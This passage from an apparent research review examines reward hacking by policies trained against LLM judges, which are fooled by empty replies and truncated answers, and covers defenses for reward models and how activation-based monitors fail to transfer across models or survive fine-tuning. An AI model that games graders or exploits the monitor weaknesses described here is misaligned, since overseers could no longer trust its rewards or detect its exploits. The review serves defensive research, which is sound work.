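The number of collapsed runs is only moderate evidence. Fisher's exact test, which measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this uneven, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 for MATH and 0.21 for GSM8K, so the GSM8K difference could easily be chance.

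The paper's stronger result uses the number of wrong answers approved in each run. If we pair every run with the ordinary judge with every run with the hardened one, the ordinary judge approved more wrong answers in 97 of the 100 pairs on MATH and about 94 of 100 on GSM8K (one-sided p < 0.001 for both). This comparison depends only on how the runs rank by that number, so the GSM8K run with 5,629 approved wrong answers doesn't dominate it.

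The policy mostly fooled the ordinary judge with empty replies, a simpler trick than the strings in the attack pool. Empty replies made up 88% of the wrong answers that judge approved. Their number fell from 11,594 to 74 with the hardened judge, so the training had protected it against more than the strings it had seen. Hardening didn't prevent the policy's answers from shrinking to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs, which is still a failure, but the hardened judge rarely rewarded the wrong ones.

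This is good evidence that hardening can help in training. But the policy and the judge both came from the Qwen family, so the runs don't show what would happen with a policy from another family. They also don't show which of the two recipes is better, because both worked about equally well on Qwen3-30B.

The team tried to compare the recipes on Omni-Judge, but the policy never exploited even the version without hardening. The policy didn't write the conversation markers that Omni-Judge is vulnerable to, and Omni-Judge rejected its empty replies. By contrast, all five training runs with General-Verifier collapsed, even though the team's transferred attacks had fooled it on less than 4% of problems in each dataset. When an answer was cut off or missing, General-Verifier often generated an answer of its own while reasoning and approved that instead.

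### What a policy is likely to find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for results like these. A policy can learn to use a trick only if it sometimes writes the trick by chance and the judge then rewards it. They define the exposure of a pattern as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

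Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.01% of answers, earns about 0.02 rewards per step. Another pattern that the judge accepts only 30% of the time, but that appears in 4% of answers, earns about 3. The policy will probably learn the second pattern first, even though the judge is much more vulnerable to the first.

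Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known patterns, seven judges and a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy almost never wrote these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so they fine-tuned it on data that included the patterns at different rates. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 training runs in the main set. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6.

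This fits Omni-Judge, whose worst weakness involves text that the policy didn't write, and General-Verifier, because a small policy often leaves answers unfinished. But Lyu and colleagues studied a single policy and had to add the patterns artificially, so their method may not predict tricks that nobody has listed beforehand.

Their results also give another reason to doubt that the backbone caused Omni-Judge's failure. They compared a fine-tuned judge with the original model it was built from. The fine-tuned judge graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The two share a backbone, so the extra weakness must have come from fine-tuning.

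Blocking one trick may also lead the policy to another. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in an earlier run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, which took only 10 more training steps in one run and 20 in the other.

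## Do defenses for scalar reward models work on every backbone?

Methods for hardening reward models have usually helped on each backbone researchers have tried, but the size of the benefit varies widely, and researchers often choose new settings for each model. The main studies hardened every reward model separately, so they don't show whether a defense built for one backbone works on another.

### Eight reward models on one benchmark

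*HARVE* introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other has one of 13 types of flaw that a reward model might overlook, such as citing invented court cases. Eight of the types concern law, policy and compliance. For those eight, the flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain much of a reward model's score.

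The researchers tested eight reward models from five product lines, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters and built on four backbone families (Qwen, InternLM2, Llama and Mistral). On average, the models scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst result was 21%, from GRM, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on legal answers that had lost caveats such as "likely" or "in most cases".

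The backbone alone can't explain that failure. A Skywork reward model also built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose the sound answer in 76% of the same pairs. When the flaw was an invented source, the Skywork model was right 85% of the time and GRM 44%. GRM did this poorly even though its developers used a recipe meant to help reward models handle unfamiliar data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* describes the recipe, which continues to train the reward model on text generation while it learns to score. Such a recipe can improve accuracy on new data in general and still leave a specific weakness.

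A larger model wasn't necessarily safer either. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model averaged 79.9%, less than the much smaller Skywork model's 82.8%.

All eight backbones shared some weaknesses. In a small sample set aside for building defenses, missing caveats and omitted parts of a legal test were among the three or four worst flaws for every backbone, and unnecessary citations were among the worst for seven.

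### Editing the final layer

HARVE is also the name of the defense, which changes only the reward model's final layer. As the first section explained, the reward is w · h, where h is the hidden state and w holds the final layer's weights. For each type of flaw, the researchers took the pairs in which the reward model had preferred the flawed answer. They subtracted the sound answer's hidden state from the flawed one's, averaged the differences and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that the reward model wrongly rewards. With one such direction, the edit is

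w_new = w − α × (w · v) × v

where α is the strength of the edit. With several directions, the edit subtracts the part of w that lies in the space they span.

Suppose w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0). A flaw that moves the hidden state 2 units along v originally adds 6 points to the reward. If α is 1, the new weights are (0, 4) and the flaw adds nothing. If α is 1.25, the new weights are (−0.75, 4) and the flaw lowers the reward by 1.5 points.

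The researchers chose an α above 1 for every model, so the edited models penalize what they used to reward. This guarantees that the average example used to build the edit now comes out right. The real test is how the models do on new pairs:

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws, original | Targeted flaws, fine-tuned | Targeted flaws, edited | Other flaws, original | Other flaws, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
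| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
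| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 80.9% |

The edit improved results on the targeted flaws for all eight models, by 15 to 36 percentage points. Results on other flaws declined slightly for three models in the researchers' table, although the researchers write that they improved for all eight.

This is good evidence that the recipe works on several backbones when someone retunes it. The researchers chose the targeted flaws, the directions and α separately for each model. They also found that too large an α lowers accuracy and that the best value differs between models.

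The fine-tuning results are closer to a test of reusing a training recipe on different models without retuning it. The researchers trained every model with the same settings on the same 157 pairs from the benchmark, mixed with 785 ordinary pairs. The Mistral model gained 16.6 points on targeted flaws, but the Skywork model built on Llama 3.2 gained only 1.8. The models had different targeted flaws and starting scores, so the backbone may not be the main reason for the gap. Still, the Mistral result would have been a poor guide to how the same training would affect other models.

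A finished edit can't be reused on most other models, because the length of w varies from 1,024 numbers in the smallest model to 6,144 in the largest. The researchers didn't try transferring an edit between the two models built on Llama 3.2, which would be a natural test because their hidden states have the same length and they started from similar weights. They also didn't train a policy with an edited reward model, and one that penalizes missing caveats might teach a policy to add too many.

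### Which training protects against which attacks?

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared defenses for three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages that match a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models. The retriever used a BERT backbone, the reranker used Qwen3 0.6B and the main reward model used Llama 3.2 3B.

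The team trained each scorer against one type of change to the text at a time, then combined four of the methods. These are the success rates of attacks on the reward model:

| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
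| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small changes to token representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

In the first three attacks, success means a rejected answer outscored the preferred one after editing. For inserted sentences, it means only that adding an irrelevant sentence raised a good answer's score. The high rates partly reflect a large search budget, and Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller budget can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Plausible word swaps almost always succeeded, even against the combined training, but they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

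The same defenses worked less well on the other scorers. Training on inserted sentences made typos and word edits succeed less often against the reward model but slightly more often against the reranker (96.2%, up from 94.2%). Training on typos and word edits made inserted sentences succeed less often against the reward model but more often against the reranker (23.0%, up from 21.1%). Training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate by 27 percentage points on the reward model and 10 on the reranker, but the attack still succeeded every time on the retriever.

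These differences show that a defense's side effects can differ between scorers, but they don't show that the backbone is responsible. The scorers also had different tasks, training data and definitions of a successful attack, and Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each kind of training separately for each scorer.

In one case they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model with the strengths they had chosen for the 3-billion-parameter one, without retuning, and then used it to train a policy. An AI judge preferred this policy's answers about 46% of the time and those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the policy also stayed closer to its starting point. So settings chosen for one model can still give some benefit on a larger model in the same family.

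Robustness may not carry over fully from one backbone to another. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork reward models built on Llama backbones with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but inserted sentences worked more often as the models got larger.

### Retraining a reward model on its own failures

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) argue that a reward model's errors depend on the model as well as its data, so the search for them should use the model itself. Their method, REFORM, steers a language model trained to write good answers toward ones the reward model scores too low. It also steers a language model trained to write bad answers toward ones the reward model scores too high.

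They applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept the new answers that reversed the ranking, labeled them correctly and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. This added only about 4,250 pairs to one dataset of 42,537.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the result on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B by padding answers, repeating harmful phrases, and misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the reward models became slightly more sensitive to capitals. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

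As with Adv-RM, rerunning REFORM on a new backbone finds the new model's failures. Pathmanathan and Huang also compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting another language model for counterexamples, neither of which uses the reward model to guide the search. Both methods found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but did poorly at finding good answers that it underrated.

This suggests that a list of failures from one reward model might miss many of another's. Comparing a Qwen model trained on the Mistral model's failures with one trained on its own failures would test this, but Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments don't include that comparison.

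### Does the training loss cause the weakness?

If reward models are fragile because of the loss used to train them, a single fix to the loss might help on every backbone. Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the lengths of the hidden states. A reward can be written as

r = |w| × |h| × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and h. The standard loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even after the model has ranked the pair correctly. In their Llama and Qwen reward models, |w| stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the gap had to grow through the hidden states. These moved further apart, and their lengths became more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text.

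The remedy adds a penalty of λ × m² to the loss, where m is the average reward in a batch and λ sets the penalty's strength. Rewards of 3 and 1 average 2, so the penalty is 4λ, while rewards of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty. The penalty therefore mainly discourages pairs in which both rewards are high or both are low.

In Hong and colleagues' derivation, the penalty pulls on each response in proportion to that response's own reward, but differentiating their formula gives every response in the batch the same pull, in proportion to the average reward. Their explanation of why the penalty works is therefore incomplete, although the penalty did make hidden-state lengths more even on both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B.

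In reruns on two small Llama models and two small Qwen models, the recipe produced better rankings of answers than the standard loss did on all four. This held for new prompts and for answers from language models that had supplied no training data. The rankings treated as correct came from another reward model, so these tests could miss any errors it shared with the models being tested.

The result on Llama 3.1 8B was more of a trade-off. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on pairs with subtle differences but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, leaving the overall score almost unchanged at 70%. The subtle pairs may matter more, since earlier research found that accuracy on them best predicted how well a policy would turn out.

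Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the same mathematics but identify a different problem. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct ranking of responses a and b, the size of the update to w is

(1 − P) × |h_a − h_b|

Suppose the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.3 in two pairs. If the hidden states are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the updates are 7 and 0.7. The model therefore learns least from answers that look alike but differ in one decisive error. Xie and colleagues correct this by giving pairs more weight when their hidden states are closer together. They report gains of more than 5% on reasoning questions in tests on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

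The update formula holds for any reward model with this loss and a linear final layer, so some version of the problem should arise in all of them, whatever the backbone. But the distances come from the backbone's hidden states, so the amount of harm and the best correction could differ from one backbone to another. Both teams mainly measured accuracy and the quality of trained policies, not resistance to deliberate attacks.

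### Robustness to rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos and swapping the format of the final answer. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy. Of the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A team that picks a new reward model by its ordinary benchmark score may therefore not get the most robust one.

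Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. They used a single Llama 3 backbone.

| RewardBench category | Original, standard training | Original, with penalty | Changed, standard training | Changed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
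| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more consistent in every category, and it also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. But the drop in accuracy from the original text to the changed text shrank partly because the model became less accurate on the original. In the safety category, it became less accurate on the changed text too.

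Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases gave little protection, as the earlier table shows. They also used a Llama reward model, so a difference in model family can't explain why their results disagree with those of Wu and colleagues. A more likely reason is that Wu and colleagues applied fixed changes, while Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that fooled each model. The two teams also used different training data and losses.

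### How much do a few successes show?

Two successes out of two are weak evidence that a recipe works everywhere. A recipe that worked on only 22% of backbones would still succeed on two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). By the same reasoning, HARVE's eight successes would rule out any success rate below about 69%. But those eight models came from only four backbone families, and four independent successes would rule out only rates below about 47%. Researchers also tend to choose popular open models instead of sampling at random, so even these limits may be too optimistic for an unusual backbone.

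Testing a training method on more backbones would strengthen the case for the method, but it wouldn't show that a defense already trained on one backbone can be transferred to another. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares training methods on reWordBench using Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, but it uses separate reward models for each backbone.

A recipe that always helps can still leave some models with higher error rates than others. After HARVE's edit, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.2 made errors on 7.6% of pairs with its targeted flaws. The smaller InternLM2 model made errors on 21.1% of pairs with its own targeted flaws, nearly three times the rate.

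## Do detectors built for one model work on another?

An ordinary probe moved unchanged to another model usually does no better than guessing, even if both models contain the information it needs. A probe has a better chance if it relies on measurements that mean the same thing in both models, but it can still fail on a new model without warning. Most of this evidence comes from chat models, and of the main studies, only the one by Beigi and colleagues uses a grader's activations.

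### Why a probe fits only one model

Suppose model A represents a hacked answer as (3, 1) and an honest one as (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives +2 for the hacked answer and −2 for the honest one. Model B holds the same information with the two numbers swapped, so the hacked answer is (1, 3) and the honest one is (3, 1). The same probe now gives −2 for the hacked answer and +2 for the honest answer, so it flags the honest one.

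Suppose both models also process a reference example, which model A represents as (1, 0) and model B as (0, 1). On model A, the hacked answer is 18.4 degrees from the reference and the honest answer is 71.6 degrees from it. Both angles are the same on model B because swapping the axes doesn't change them. A probe that flags any answer within 45 degrees of the reference therefore works on both models.

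Rotating a hidden state of any size doesn't change these angles either. A random rotation would usually leave an ordinary probe with accuracy close to chance, as with the attacks on hidden states described earlier.

Other differences do change the angles. Suppose model C matches model A except that its second number is four times as large. The hacked answer is then (3, 4), 53.1 degrees from the reference, and the honest one is (1, 12), 85.2 degrees away. The hacked answer is still closer, but a 45-degree threshold would miss it. Only experiments can show how well angles carry over between real models.

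### Anchored representations

The largest test of this idea comes from Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They pick a set of reference examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. Write g(x) for the list of numbers formed by joining a model's hidden states from all its layers when it processes an example x. The angle between two such lists is

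s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| × |v|))

and the anchored representation of x is the list of its angles to the k anchors:

R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), s(g(x), g(a₂)), …, s(g(x), g(a_k))]

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, g(x) contains 131,072 numbers. The length of g(x) differs between models, but R(x) always has k entries, and each entry refers to the same anchor in every model. A linear probe trained on R(x) in one model can therefore run on another. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its outputs or train a translation between the models. Joining all the layers also removes the need to match individual layers between the models.

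Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task, all on chat models:

- **Trivia:** just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, the probe predicted which option was correct.
- **Safety:** the probe read the model's activations during its reply and predicted whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label the reply unsafe.
- **Mathematics:** after the first 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right.

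The experiments used 600 anchors for safety and 300 for the other tasks. The trivia and safety tests covered six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral 7B. Several of these models solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe, so the mathematics test used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

Each model took a turn as the target, with the others supplying probes. To choose among those probes, the researchers tested each one on the other source models and kept the one with the best average. They call this calibrated transfer. It needs labels from the source models but none from the target. These are the average AUROCs:

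| Task | Ordinary probe, trained on target | Anchored probe, trained on target | Anchored probe, moved from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (trivia, two options) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (trivia, two options) | 94.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| SciQ (trivia, two options) | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 96.5% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 88.6% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
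| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 81.8% | 78.0% |

Guessing scores 50%, so Bakker and Louizos compare how far each probe scores above that. On mathematics, the moved probe scored 78.0% and the anchored probe 81.8%, so the moved probe kept 88% of the anchored probe's advantage over guessing. It kept an average of 91% on trivia and 85% on safety. On mathematics, the moved probe also did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model.

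A comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B shows that the anchors matter. These models have the same number of layers and hidden-state length, so an ordinary probe from one can run unchanged on the other. Ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance level, while anchored probes transferred well.

A probe can transfer between models even if their anchors aren't matched exactly. In one safety test, the researchers hid which anchor was which and matched them between models using only the distances between anchors. They got 20.7% of the matches right, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes that used these mostly wrong matches kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The probes seem to depend more on the general arrangement of the anchors than on any single one.

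These averages include transfer within a family, which is an easier test than transfer to a new family. Five of the six models in the trivia and safety tests are Llama or Qwen models, so most targets could receive a probe built on another model from the same family.

### Where anchored probes fail

Bakker and Louizos also moved the probes to models outside the original groups, without changing the probes or the way they chose them. The trivia row averages six versions of the datasets:

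| Task | Original group | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 89.6% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| BeaverTails | 86.4% | 79.2% | 63.0% | 57.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 83.6% | 87.6% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| Mathematics | 78.0% | – | – | 52.4% |

The clearest failure is on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Probes trained on other models could barely predict whether its mathematics would be correct, but a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78%. The information was therefore present in GPT-OSS, but the rule learned on other models didn't fit it. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. This may have contributed to the failure, but the model differs from the others in many other ways too. Trivia probes transferred to it very well, so transfer on one task doesn't guarantee transfer on another.

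The BeaverTails figures are much less certain. Only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' replies were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200, and one OLMo test set had none. The standard error for GPT-OSS is 12.6 percentage points. Toxic-chat is better evidence of a real loss because each test set had about 20 unsafe replies, and the 66.9% for GPT-OSS has a standard error of only 3.8 points.

Transfer also failed within the original group. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, probes trained on the other five models performed close to chance on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B itself worked well. Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate of the six at answering these questions. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred less well to models that answered less accurately.

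A test on three sizes of Llama fits this pattern. A probe moved from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one reached 94.8% on MMLU, close to the 96.0% for a probe trained on the larger model. Probes moved to the 1-billion-parameter model were near chance, but even a probe trained on it reached only 68.2%. Moving probes to a more capable model may therefore be safer than moving them to a weaker one. But a larger target isn't always easier, since GPT-OSS has more parameters than any of the models that supplied its mathematics probes.

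AUROC also understates the loss. Monitoring is usually practical only with a limited number of false alarms, so Bakker and Louizos measured how many positive cases a probe caught while flagging 10% of the negative ones. Transferred probes caught 88% on MMLU but only 34% on two-option TruthfulQA, compared with 10% for guessing. Losses on the safety tasks were also larger by this measure than by AUROC. A team without labeled examples to set the threshold might do worse.

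Results were uneven when both the model and the data changed. Safety probes scored 79.6% when transferred from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, but only 65.1% in the other direction. Mathematics probes scored 70.5% when transferred to another model and to GSM8K, an easier set of problems. An ordinary probe tested on the model it was trained on scored only 63.0% on GSM8K, so changing the data can reduce performance more than changing the model.

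### Giving every model's activations the same shape

A detector can accept input from any model without working on every model. In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) record a model's hidden states at every layer and generated token, then compress them into a fixed-size grid. A small classifier uses the grid to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same chat model and task, its average AUROC was 82.5% across three models and four tasks.

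The average fell to 51.0% when the classifier was trained on two models and tested on the third. Transfer between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 gave 52.0% in one direction and 51.7% in the other, even though the two share a family and a tokenizer. A classifier trained on the larger version averaged 86.8% on the three short-answer tasks. Both models therefore contained the information, but what the classifier learned from one didn't transfer to the other.

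The grid has the same shape for every model, but its entries don't have the same meaning. Each column averages a block of neighboring numbers in the hidden state, and each model arranges those numbers differently. On one task, shuffling the numbers before averaging lowered the AUROC from 88.6% to 71.3%, so the classifier relies on their arrangement. Anchors avoid this problem because each entry refers to the same example in every model. The two studies used different tasks and classifiers, so the anchors may not explain the whole difference in results.

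The failed transfers would also be easy to miss, because the classifier kept giving confident estimates that were little better than random. On a new model, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was about 34 percentage points, compared with about 6 on the model it was trained for. Someone would need labeled answers from the new model to notice the problem.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported almost no similarity between the directions of probes trained on models from four families. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so they are not currently evidence on this question. Even a valid finding of low similarity would be weak evidence about transfer. In the example with two numbers, the best probes for models A and B point in opposite directions, although the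 models hold exactly the same information.

### A detector that uses token probabilities

Another way around the problem is to avoid using hidden states. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, built LeakGauge, which detects attacks that try to make a chat model reveal confidential text, such as its developer's instructions. LeakGauge adds a fixed sentence to the end of the input, written as if the model were saying that it will disclose the text. It then records the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a network with fewer than 500 parameters converts these probabilities into a risk score.

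The team trained a network for each of 11 models, and every network had an AUROC of at least 94% on new attacks against new confidential text. They then tested some of the networks on other models without retraining. Between models of the same family (Gemma, Qwen or Llama), the AUROC ranged from 87% to 97%. Between families, it varied more and depended on the pair of models.

The probability of a word means the same thing in every model, so LeakGauge doesn't have to translate between models' hidden coordinates. But two models can assign a high probability to the same sentence in different situations, which may be why transfer was less reliable between families. These results suggest that an old detector could be a reasonable starting point for a new version within the same family, but they give much less reason to rely on it for a model from another developer.

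Replacing the sentence with an unrelated one lowered the AUROC on new attacks and new text by an average of 17.8 percentage points. A version that used only the probabilities of the last 20 input tokens did well on familiar attacks but often failed on new ones, even with the model unchanged. On Llama 4 Scout, for instance, its AUROC fell from 98.3% to 55.7%.

### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

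Developers often modify a model instead of replacing it. They may quantize it (store its weights with less precision to save memory) or fine-tune it for a new purpose. The hidden state keeps its length, so a probe trained on the original model still runs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether it still works.

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect four things in a user's prompt: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse (as opposed to safe requests that look similar). Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only an adapter. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

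| Update | Median change in AUROC (points) | Probes that lost 5 points or more | Probes that ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | −0.2 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | −0.6 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.6 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

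Quantization did little harm, but fine-tuning often made probes much worse. Merging the adapter into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the fine-tuning itself, not from how the developer stored the result. The percentages cover 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed, but only two models and four tasks. Many of the combinations are closely related, so they provide weaker evidence than 2,520 independent results would. The last two kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen.

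How often probes degraded depended heavily on their task. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 5 points, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Fine-tuning a model to refuse more requests left the refusal probes fairly stable, while fine-tuning it to remove personal information did the most damage to the probes for personal information. So retraining a behavior sometimes damages the probe that monitors it.

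The information was usually still in the updated models, since new probes that Duan trained on them typically recovered 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. Duan runs the same prompts through the old and updated models, fits a matrix M that maps each new hidden state h onto the old one, and then applies the old probe to M × h instead of h. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed a repair. In all 111, this method recovered at least half the loss or brought the AUROC back above 70%, which was Duan's standard for success. For personal information, it restored the typical AUROC to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the updates.

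The repair requires the old model, because each prompt must pass through both versions. The same kind of matrix could in principle connect models from different families, even if their hidden states have different lengths. Duan tested it only between versions of the same model, which are probably much more alike than models from different families.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before testing the updated model. For types of update it had not seen, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple rule based on past averages. For a chat model it had not seen, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64). Duan recommends using such predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace the tests.

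Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment with anchored probes, which were more stable than ordinary ones after quantization and after fine-tuning. But they tested only the refusal task, on which Duan's ordinary probes were already the most stable.

None of these models is a grader, but Li and colleagues hardened a judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* by fine-tuning it with an adapter, the kind of update that damaged Duan's probes most. A team that hardens its judge this way could break an older probe that is still running on it. Retesting the probe afterward would show whether it still works.

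### Reading a reward model's activations

Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues, is more directly relevant to protecting a grader. Its auditor is a small network that reads a reward model's hidden state just before the final layer and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine rather than an exploit.

The model that searches for exploits, called the hacker, earns more when the reward model scores its answer highly and the auditor believes the answer is genuine. The auditor then trains on the hacker's latest answers, along with older ones that it had trouble recognizing. After this contest, the researchers freeze the auditor and use it while training an ordinary policy, which earns

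r(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

where r is the reward, A is the auditor's estimate and γ controls how harshly the method treats suspicious answers. Suppose γ is 2 and two answers both have a reward of 0.9. If the auditor gives the first an estimate of 0.9 and the second 0.2, the policy earns 0.73 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

The reward model's activations contained useful information that its score did not. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. Rewards averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so the score could hardly separate them. The auditor, which read the activations, gave average estimates of 0.89 and 0.21, while GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

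The transfer tests changed the kind of exploit but did not change the reward model. The researchers trained each auditor on one exploit, either sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), unnecessary length, or cheating on code tests, and then tested it on the other two. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 75% to 77%, close to the 79% for an auditor trained and tested on length. Transfer to or from code cheating was much weaker, at 55% to 62%, compared with 84% for an auditor trained and tested on code cheating.

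The same pattern appeared when the auditors guided training. With ordinary training, the policy cheated on 61.3% of the coding tasks. An auditor trained on code cheating lowered this to 19.6%, but one trained on sycophancy lowered it only to 48.2%. A detector can therefore miss much of a kind of hacking it wasn't trained on, even when the grader stays the same.

The paper also reports that the auditor misclassified only 4% to 9% of genuine answers and of exploits, which is hard to reconcile with its 79% AUROC for length. Error rates that low would require an AUROC of at least 85%, so the two results can't come from the same test.

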